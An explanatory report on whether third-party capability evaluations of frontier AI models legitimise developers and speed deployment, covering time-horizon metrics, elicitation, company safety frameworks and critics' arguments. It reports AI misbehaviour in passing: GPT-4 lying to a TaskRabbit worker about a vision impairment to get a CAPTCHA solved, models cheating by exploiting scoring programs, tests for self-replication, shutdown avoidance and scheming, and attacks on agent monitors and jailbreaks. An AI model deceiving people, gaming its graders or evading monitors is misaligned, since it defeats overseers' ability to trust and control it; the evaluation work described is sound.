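# Do third-party AI capability evaluations legitimise frontier developers and speed up deployment?

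## What is a third-party capability evaluation, and who carries it out?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation is third-party when an organisation other than the model's developer runs it. This report concerns models from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their outside testers include METR, an American nonprofit, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Evaluators often test a model before its release, and the developer may then report some of the results in a system card, the document it publishes with the model.

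Third-party capability evaluation dates from 2023. Its supporters think nobody can hold back a dangerous model without first knowing what it can do. Critics think the testing gives companies a kind of endorsement while they carry on much as they would have without it.

### What a test measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a task. The model must write a short program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Software scores the attempt as a success or a failure. The task takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Without this human baseline, a reader could not tell whether a model that passed had done something trivial or something hard.

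Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, turned 170 tasks, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, into a single number for each model. They fitted this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which the researchers call the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter, which implies that a model like o3 would succeed on a typical 56-minute task a little under two-thirds of the time.

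A time horizon describes only typical performance, because tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human completion times are also rough. METR times only successful attempts, and only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two suites that contain the longer tasks. The people also had no prior familiarity with the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

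Models have since become too capable for the original tasks to measure them well. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests for other dangers. To test hacking ability, evaluators may ask an agent to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. For weapons, they can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Specialists can also probe a model by hand. These results do not measure risk by themselves. To estimate risk, the Institute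 argues, evaluators also need a detailed account of how a given ability would lead to harm, and building that account often requires sensitive information about who might try to cause that harm.

### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If they ask a model to break into a practice server but give it no way to run commands, it will fail, mainly because of the set-up. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, so that a low score indicates low ability. The AI Security Institute lists the usual methods: better prompts, better settings, extra training on the kind of task being tested (fine-tuning), ways around the model's refusals, and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps.

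Poor elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails a dangerous task may only have lacked the right tools. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, saw how much fine-tuning could change the results in 2023, when it gave twelve tasks to agents built on two versions of GPT-4. The later version completed three more tasks than the earlier one, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, without these tasks in mind. Someone determined to misuse a model could get even more out of it, and the AI Security Institute concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most that such a person might extract.

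Testers can also overestimate a model's capability if they tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for scoring. METR therefore adjusts its tools on a small development set and scores the model on a separate, larger one, with six runs per task. Staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program, or ran out of budget. This process takes at least one to two weeks. The AI Security Institute's lightest tier of automated tests takes a few days, but the Institute has low confidence in it as a guide to a model's best performance. A tight schedule before a release can therefore make the results less reliable.

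### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "evaluation" loosely, for at least four activities that give an outsider quite different grounds for trust.

The evaluations described so far test a model's abilities. At best, they support a claim such as "with these tools and this much effort, the model could not do X".

Testing safeguards means attacking the protections around a model, such as its refusals or the systems that watch for misuse. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the industry body's member companies, distinguishes assessments of capability from assessments of mitigations. This distinction makes sense because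 a very capable model may be safe to release behind strong safeguards, and a test of its abilities doesn't measure how strong those safeguards are.

Reviewing a risk argument is more like refereeing a paper. The developer writes a risk report explaining how much danger it thinks its models pose, given its own practices, and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on risks from automated research.

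An audit requires more than any of these. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier developers, they also require deep, secure access to non-public information. They wrote that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Slightly at odds with this, they counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR has written that it never intended to claim to have audited anything.

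The label matters because it affects what readers expect. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors take on a more modest job. If readers mistake a capability test for an audit, the gap could be even wider.

### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded by donations from sources including Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, which is itself a prominent evaluator. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR reported in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that its share of a single philanthropic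 award was about $17 million. It takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on them for access and uses substantial amounts of free model time from them.

Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, focuses on deception. It tests whether a model will mislead its users or developers, or pursue a goal they did not give it. Much of this testing measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, and only partly measures capability.

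The two best-known public evaluators are in the UK and the US, and taxpayers fund both. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, how they affect people and society, and how robust their safeguards are. As a state body, it can draw on national security expertise that a charity lacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department, and concentrates on national security risks, including cyber and biological ones. The two bodies have tested models together.

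Commercial firms make up the rest. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, sells testing to AI developers and specialises in measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The developers whose models it tests are also its customers, as in financial auditing.

These organisations get unusual access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators work with the same public product as any other user, and only a few can test a model before release or get access beyond the public interface.

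### The 2023 pilots and the reasons behind them

The field grew out of a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in California. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the outcome. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The team ran it inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In a well-known exercise, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the CAPTCHA answer.

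ARC nonetheless found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. The team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published the finding with the caveat that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. Later that year ARC Evals issued its first public report, on agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. One agent, told to use a fake email to get a student volunteer's password, researched a different person with the same name.

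In 2023, Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained the reasoning behind its work. If an AI system ever caused a catastrophe, she argued, someone would have chosen to build or deploy it, probably because they wrongly believed it was safe, or because they knew the risk and felt that a rival would go ahead regardless. Good measurement could correct the mistaken belief. It could also give companies a concrete line at which they could agree in advance to stop or add protections, which would ease the fear that a less careful competitor would overtake them. Barnes hoped that friendly companies would adopt such standards first and that governments would then make them compulsory. This might gain something like a year of extra time when models were already very capable.

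Barnes also raised the concern that ARC's work on drawing out dangerous abilities could draw attention to them, or leak techniques that made models more capable in general. She argued that ARC's contribution would be small compared with what the companies and the public were already doing, and she planned to set up an oversight board and not to publish such findings by default.

Much of this argument depends on companies tying their conduct to the results. If nobody has promised to act on a measurement, it can still correct a false belief, but it does not change the competitive pressure. The argument also dates from a time when the whole case for safety was that models lacked dangerous abilities. The models of early 2023 were unable to carry out a takeover, but they did not refuse to attempt one when testers asked. That case for safety has weakened as models have become more capable, and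 METR now also studies whether agents might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would detect and contain such behaviour.

### What is in dispute

Evaluators and governments openly aim to raise trust. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, wrote in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) that third-party evaluators are "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". The AI Security Institute uses almost the same words. To legitimise a developer here means to raise outsiders' trust in its decisions, which is fine when the evidence warrants that trust. Critics argue that it often does not. They say that a narrow test, done in limited time on a model that may not be the final one, leaves the public with the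 impression that somebody independent has found the product safe. The AI Security Institute itself considers the science too young for evaluations to certify that a product is safe.

Whether evaluations lead companies to release models sooner is a separate question from whether they inflate trust. A clean result might remove a reason to wait, reassure a hesitant customer or regulator, or take the place of a law that would have imposed a delay. Testing might equally delay a release by some weeks, or reveal a fault that the company has to fix before launch. Inflated trust need not change the release date if the company would have launched on the same day without an outside tester, and a well-founded evaluation could speed up a launch by settling a doubt. Measuring the effect on release timing therefore requires estimating what the company would otherwise have done, which outsiders can seldom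 observe.

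## How do evaluation results enter a company's decision to release a model?

Barnes's 2023 case for testing depended on companies promising in advance to act on the results. Frontier developers have since published such promises in safety frameworks, which are policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or to a halt. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies treat outside results as evidence for their own decision-makers to weigh, and none lets an outside evaluator block a release.

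### From threat model to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest sequence of steps. It begins with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It keeps threat models for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, approves these threat models.

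OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each area. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical one. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

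Next, before deployment, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and compare its scores with levels they set beforehand. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". It isn't bound by the scores, because OpenAI allows "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

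Outside evaluations mostly take place during the deep dive, which also includes laboratory studies and probing by human experts. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The company therefore decides whether an outside test is needed, usually after seeing its own results.

Once a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group may recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. Only OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

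OpenAI publishes the scope and results of its testing and its reasons for releasing the model, usually in the system card, though it may redact parts. Readers therefore see an outside evaluator's findings after the company has decided to release the model.

The Critical level has already strained this procedure, because OpenAI was still working out what the level required when it already had a Critical model. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might already have reached it in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification under the existing framework and described stronger safeguards for the release.

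### How Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

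Anthropic has also partly detached its risk assessment from individual releases. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering all its public models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release that follows. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

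Anthropic gives outsiders a more definite role than OpenAI does. It must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic selects the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust approves them. Together, the reviewers see the whole report with almost no redactions, and they may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

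The timing limits what a reviewer can change. The two executives normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week after that. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will usually seek feedback from trusted outsiders before the executives decide, but it does not promise to publish that feedback. It wants the formal reviews to have "significant weight" with the public and its own staff. A critical review could embarrass the company, and staff might press for changes, but the executives don't have to wait for the review or follow it, so it mostly affects what other people think of the decision.

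About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is closer to an audit than the other reviews because it compares the company's conduct with a written standard, but it does not assess whether the company's decisions were good.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, with a newer set of lower levels for significant but less severe risks. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels so that a model is less likely to cross one unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse the danger, "involving internal and external experts as needed". If it reaches a critical level, they also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "The appropriate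 governance function" then decides whether the risk is acceptable, but Google does not say which person or committee this is. If a model at a critical level poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not mitigated, the company "aims" to share information with government authorities, but it does not commit to seeking their approval.

All three companies also allow their rivals' conduct to affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may treat the availability of a similar, poorly protected model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Some of Anthropic's commitments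 have the opposite effect. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

These clauses are defensible, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But Barnes had hoped for a concrete line that would free companies from worrying about less careful competitors. Under these clauses a competitor can move the line by selling a dangerous model, so an evaluator who shows that a model has a dangerous ability cannot be sure what the company will do.

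### Ruling a capability out, or failing to

A low score is most useful to a company when it rules out a capability. Google's framework has the plainest rule: if the assessment finds the model below every capability level, Google treats the risk as acceptable, and the framework requires no further safeguards before release.

Ruling out an ability is hard because scores depend on how well testers elicit it. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. Suppose a company sets its danger threshold at 60% on some test and the model scores 45%. The score rules out the ability only if better tools, more skilful prompting and later improvements could not together add 15 points, which the test itself cannot establish.

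Anthropic's first policy put a number on this margin, calling for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped the number and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The company also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated a model was low.

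Sometimes staff cannot make that case, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Under a precautionary rule, the company still applies the safeguards. To trigger them, an outside evaluator may only need to give a good reason to distrust the low score, whereas a company that waits for proof of danger needs the evaluator to demonstrate the dangerous ability itself. A few runs in which an outside team got noticeably further than the company's own testers could therefore matter a great deal under a precautionary rule and hardly at all when the company waits for proof.

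### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced this situation in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level (ASL-3) applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that ability for every earlier model.

Anthropic could no longer rule out the ability in Claude Opus 4 because the model's knowledge of the field had improved, but it had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and judged that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. On the same day it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

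The safeguards against misuse included classifiers (separate AI systems that scan requests and answers for help with such weapons) and rewards for people who reported ways around them. Other safeguards protected the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, from theft. Anthropic had published plans for both kinds in October 2024, so it had plans ready to apply when the doubt arose.

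The case partly supports the defenders of evaluation. Anthropic put costly protections on a product without waiting for proof of harm, because it no longer found its test results reassuring. However, Anthropic still released the model, and its doubt affected only the terms of the release.

Anthropic also controlled the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. The only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded before were highly sophisticated ones working under the control of a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards)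 than through theft. That may well be right, but the company revised the requirement and judged its own compliance within about a week, and no outsider had to agree to either.

A company that is unsure whether a model crosses a threshold can take different kinds of precaution. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. To avoid relying only on its judgement about the threshold, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6, which METR then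 reviewed. The precaution was therefore a written argument rather than a set of working safeguards, as it had been for Opus 4.

### What companies want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, gives three purposes for third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test on which a model scored just below a threshold, or examine whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. An assessor can also check the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for mistakes such as treating a failure to find evidence of danger as proof that there is none. OpenAI used confirmation when assessing whether someone could fine-tune one of its models to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI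 says it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks because repeating the work would have been expensive. Their feedback led it to change the final fine-tuning process.

To test robustness, assessors use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. These can expose faults that the developer's tests would miss, even if repeated carefully.

In supplementation, outside evaluators do work for which the developer may lack expertise, as in a specialised or classified field, or staff, as in a busy period of testing. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such work is less about judging safety claims than about extending what the developer can do. Readers of a system card could easily miss this distinction, because "an outside organisation tested the model" may describe either a check on the company's conclusion or contract work that contributed to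 it. Only a check gives much independent reason to believe the conclusion.

None of the three purposes gives outside assessors a veto over release. A Frontier Model Forum report says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. The report describes how member companies work and does not set a standard for them, so a veto there would be surprising. It does confirm that the limits in the three frameworks reflect a shared understanding of the role of outside assessors.

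### What has changed since 2024

In mid-2024 companies made little use of outside evaluators, even as advisers. METR's team had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since. In the only recent publicly known case of a developer sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release, Google DeepMind had given the UK institute minimal access. Google had also let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the option of turning off its safety filters. Companies more often relied on red-teaming, in which experts might each spend about ten hours probing a model, whereas a specialist evaluator's suite of tests could take thousands of hours to develop. Anthropic had complained that working with METR required a lot of scientific and engineering support from Anthropic itself.

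Evaluators have since gained much deeper access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would begin working inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Their work goes well beyond capability tests, as they are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI has drawn up protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes.

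OpenAI became more specific about its terms for outside safety assessors in September 2026, when it published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). It asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it also means the public may not hear of a fault until the company can announce a fix.

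## Why do critics say evaluations shift the burden of proof and displace regulation?

Gabriel Alfour, a campaigner for far stricter limits on AI, makes the most complete attack on third-party evaluation. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026), he argues that the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute is harmful, deserves no further investment and should perhaps stop. Alfour advises ControlAI, which he says seeks "an international prohibition" on superintelligent AI, and he helped to found it, according to its profile of him.

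Alfour thinks evaluations put the burden of proof on the public and displace the laws that could stop a dangerous system. He also accuses the evaluators of depending on the companies they test, but these two political arguments would matter even if the evaluators were fully independent.

### The burden-of-proof argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Leading AI researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it.
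2. When experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme might kill everyone, the people running it should stop unless they can show that it will not.
3. AI developers should therefore have to show that their work is safe before they continue.
4. Outside evaluation lets developers continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.
5. Outside evaluation therefore puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

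The experts' warnings are documented. The rule about what to do when experts disagree is a moral principle, so data cannot settle it, and a reader might accept it but reject Alfour's demand for proof "beyond a shadow of doubt". The claim about how evaluation works is empirical, and most of the replies address it.

Critics made this argument early in the field's history. In April 2023, a blog post called *Shifting the burden of proof* objected that some evaluators seemed to presume a model safe whenever they failed to find evidence of danger. The post contrasted this with American drug regulation, which it described as requiring a company to do the research, report the risks and wait for Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval before selling a drug.

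One reader who replied to the post agreed with the norm but preferred the term "burden of evidence", because developers could hardly prove safety conclusively. The reader expected a company to report, as evidence, that it had put a certain amount of effort into attacking its model and had found no problems. Such a report is an evaluation result, so developers who had to show safety would still need tests, just as drug companies need trials.

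The two systems lead to different outcomes when a test is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model fails most of the tasks, but the evaluators suspect that better tools would raise its score. The developer cannot release the model yet if it has to show safety, but it can if the evaluators have to show danger. Anthropic's precautionary release of Claude Opus 4 fell between these two cases. So Alfour's description fits some company policies better than others, and it isn't true of evaluation in general.

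### Did evaluators move the burden?

Alfour also claims that evaluators have moved the burden of proof away from companies. GenericModel, a commenter on his essay, replied that companies in common-law countries never had that burden. An activity there is legal until a law restricts it, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade legislators. On this view, evaluators have not relieved companies of any legal duty.

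I think a weaker, political version of Alfour's claim survives this reply.

 

In an exchange on Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, one participant expected evidence about risk to be sparse, partly because companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. The participant argued that the public could then hear either that companies cannot make a case for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, or that nobody has compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like permission to go ahead. An evaluator who reports only that a test found nothing encourages the second interpretation, whatever the law requires.

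The reply in that exchange accepted that developers should carry the burden, but predicted that asking them for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect this. Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Requiring developers to show safety might therefore stop development, or it might leave regulators with many weak arguments. The outcome would depend on who judged the arguments and how strictly.

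Some evaluators now ask developers to make the case themselves. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the organisation criticised the habit of treating unreleased systems as completely safe, and called for earlier tests and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely:

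- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

This is close to what Alfour wants, at least for one kind of danger, and it contradicts his picture of evaluators who start by assuming that companies may carry on. But Apollo Research cannot enforce it. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside companies verify or falsify the developers' safety claims, and concedes that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

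In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose keeping evaluations but placing the burden of proof on developers by law. Regulation would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer would have to defend the assumptions that it had considered all the serious ways its model could cause harm, that its test tasks resembled the real dangers, and that it had adequately elicited the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned about human extinction from AI, think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. If they are right, a low score alone would seldom satisfy such a law.

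### Whether accurate results breed complacency

Another commenter on Alfour's essay, who thought he had overstated his case, argued that people like evaluations partly because reporting facts seems cooperative, while campaigning for regulation can cause conflict and polarisation. But the commenter expected that ambitious and powerful people will one day wish they had made advanced AI their top priority years earlier, and will then regret any conversation that left them less worried, even an accurate one. On this view, telling someone unfamiliar with AI that a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe does them no favour. The commenter concluded that selectively sharing information that prompts people to act is more cooperative, but admitted that this reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions.

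The worry is reasonable when people take "not yet" to mean "not soon". Evaluators can reduce that risk by reporting how fast an ability is growing as well as its current level, as METR does when it compares time horizons across successive models. Publishing only alarming results would be a poor remedy, because lawmakers who found out would have good reason to discount them.

### The displacement argument

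Alfour's other argument is about where effort goes:

1. Outside evaluations reduce risk only if something forces developers to act on a dangerous result.
2. No law does this.
3. Evaluations therefore achieve little until such a law exists.
4. Evaluations attract money, people and attention that would otherwise go into winning such a law.
5. Evaluations therefore make the law they depend on less likely.

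He adds that, as far as he knows, an outside evaluation has never forced a company to block or postpone a model.

Alfour cites Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) to support the idea that evaluations depend on law. He quotes two of its assumptions, that regulations demand external audits and that they demand action after worrying results, and calls both clearly wrong. But Apollo presented them as assumptions about the future, not as descriptions of the law in 2023, and warned that if they failed, auditing might not be a good use of talent and time. The same document says that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations at the time.

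Alfour is right that evaluations depend on laws. Apollo wrote that there is "not much point in doing audits" if the recommendations lead to no improvement in safety. But he goes too far in saying that evaluations depend *entirely* on laws that already exist, because Apollo also expected evaluations to help create such laws. For example, a demonstration that a model had superhuman hacking skills might persuade policymakers to require safety measures or slow AI down. Apollo also listed lobbying for good regulation among the advantages of external auditors, because it thought AI had far too little regulation.

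Apollo also anticipated much of the later criticism in the document. It warned that audits could create false confidence, that companies might use them as fig leaves or as legal shields after an accident, and that existing tests could at best show that a dangerous ability was present and could not rule one out. Its list of the benefits of effective audits helps the critics more than anything Alfour quotes from the document. Apollo wrote that auditing "derisks investments", which could bring more money into AI, and that it could increase public trust and so spread the technology's use. Apollo meant this as a way for people to enjoy the benefits of safe AI, but audits that only appeared effective could have the same commercial result.

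### Which comes first, the tests or the law?

Several commenters disputed Alfour's claim that the necessary laws do not exist. GenericModel listed the European Union's AI Act, state laws in New York, Texas and California, and South Korea's framework act, and believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. Another commenter pointed to the outside evaluations in the EU's code of practice. These examples undercut that claim, but they are weaker evidence against Alfour's deeper complaint, because he wants a ban on dangerous capabilities and the commenters did not name a law that imposes one. In his replies to GenericModel, Alfour addressed only two narrower points, about the company Goodfire and about staff moving between evaluators and developers.

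A different reply disputes that testing and lawmaking compete. One commenter called good regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, since legislators find it hard to pass a rule when nobody has worked out how to apply it. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it settle the details later, but that takes more political will, and the agency might become bureaucratic and achieve nothing. Another commenter observed that if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to require companies to cooperate with them. A ban on models that can "substantially help" with a biological weapon, for example, would be unenforceable until someone had designed a test for that ability and trained people to run it.

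This is a good reason to have some evaluators before there is a law. But a funder can't use it to decide how many are needed, or when the next grant would do more good if it went to campaigners.

GenericModel also pointed to the history of the FDA, an agency that *Shifting the burden of proof* had held up as a model. Americans could once sell almost any medicine, and regulation then grew in stages. In GenericModel's account, the government could make manufacturers prove safety and effectiveness in 1962 because earlier rules had laid the groundwork and a disaster had caused a public outcry. (In fact, a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, already required manufacturers to show safety before sale; the 1962 law added effectiveness.) GenericModel hopes AI regulation can go through the same process much faster, with evaluations as part of the groundwork.

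The history of drug law is less reassuring for someone who, like Alfour, fears extinction. Disasters created the political will for the decisive steps in drug law. A country can learn from a poisoned medicine, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. The analogy works better for smaller AI accidents that might come first.

### PauseAI's more favourable view

Alfour recommends MIRI and PauseAI as allies for people who leave evaluation work. But Barnett and Thiergart, at MIRI, wanted to reform evaluations rather than abandon them, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful AI, thinks evaluations could help bring about that halt.

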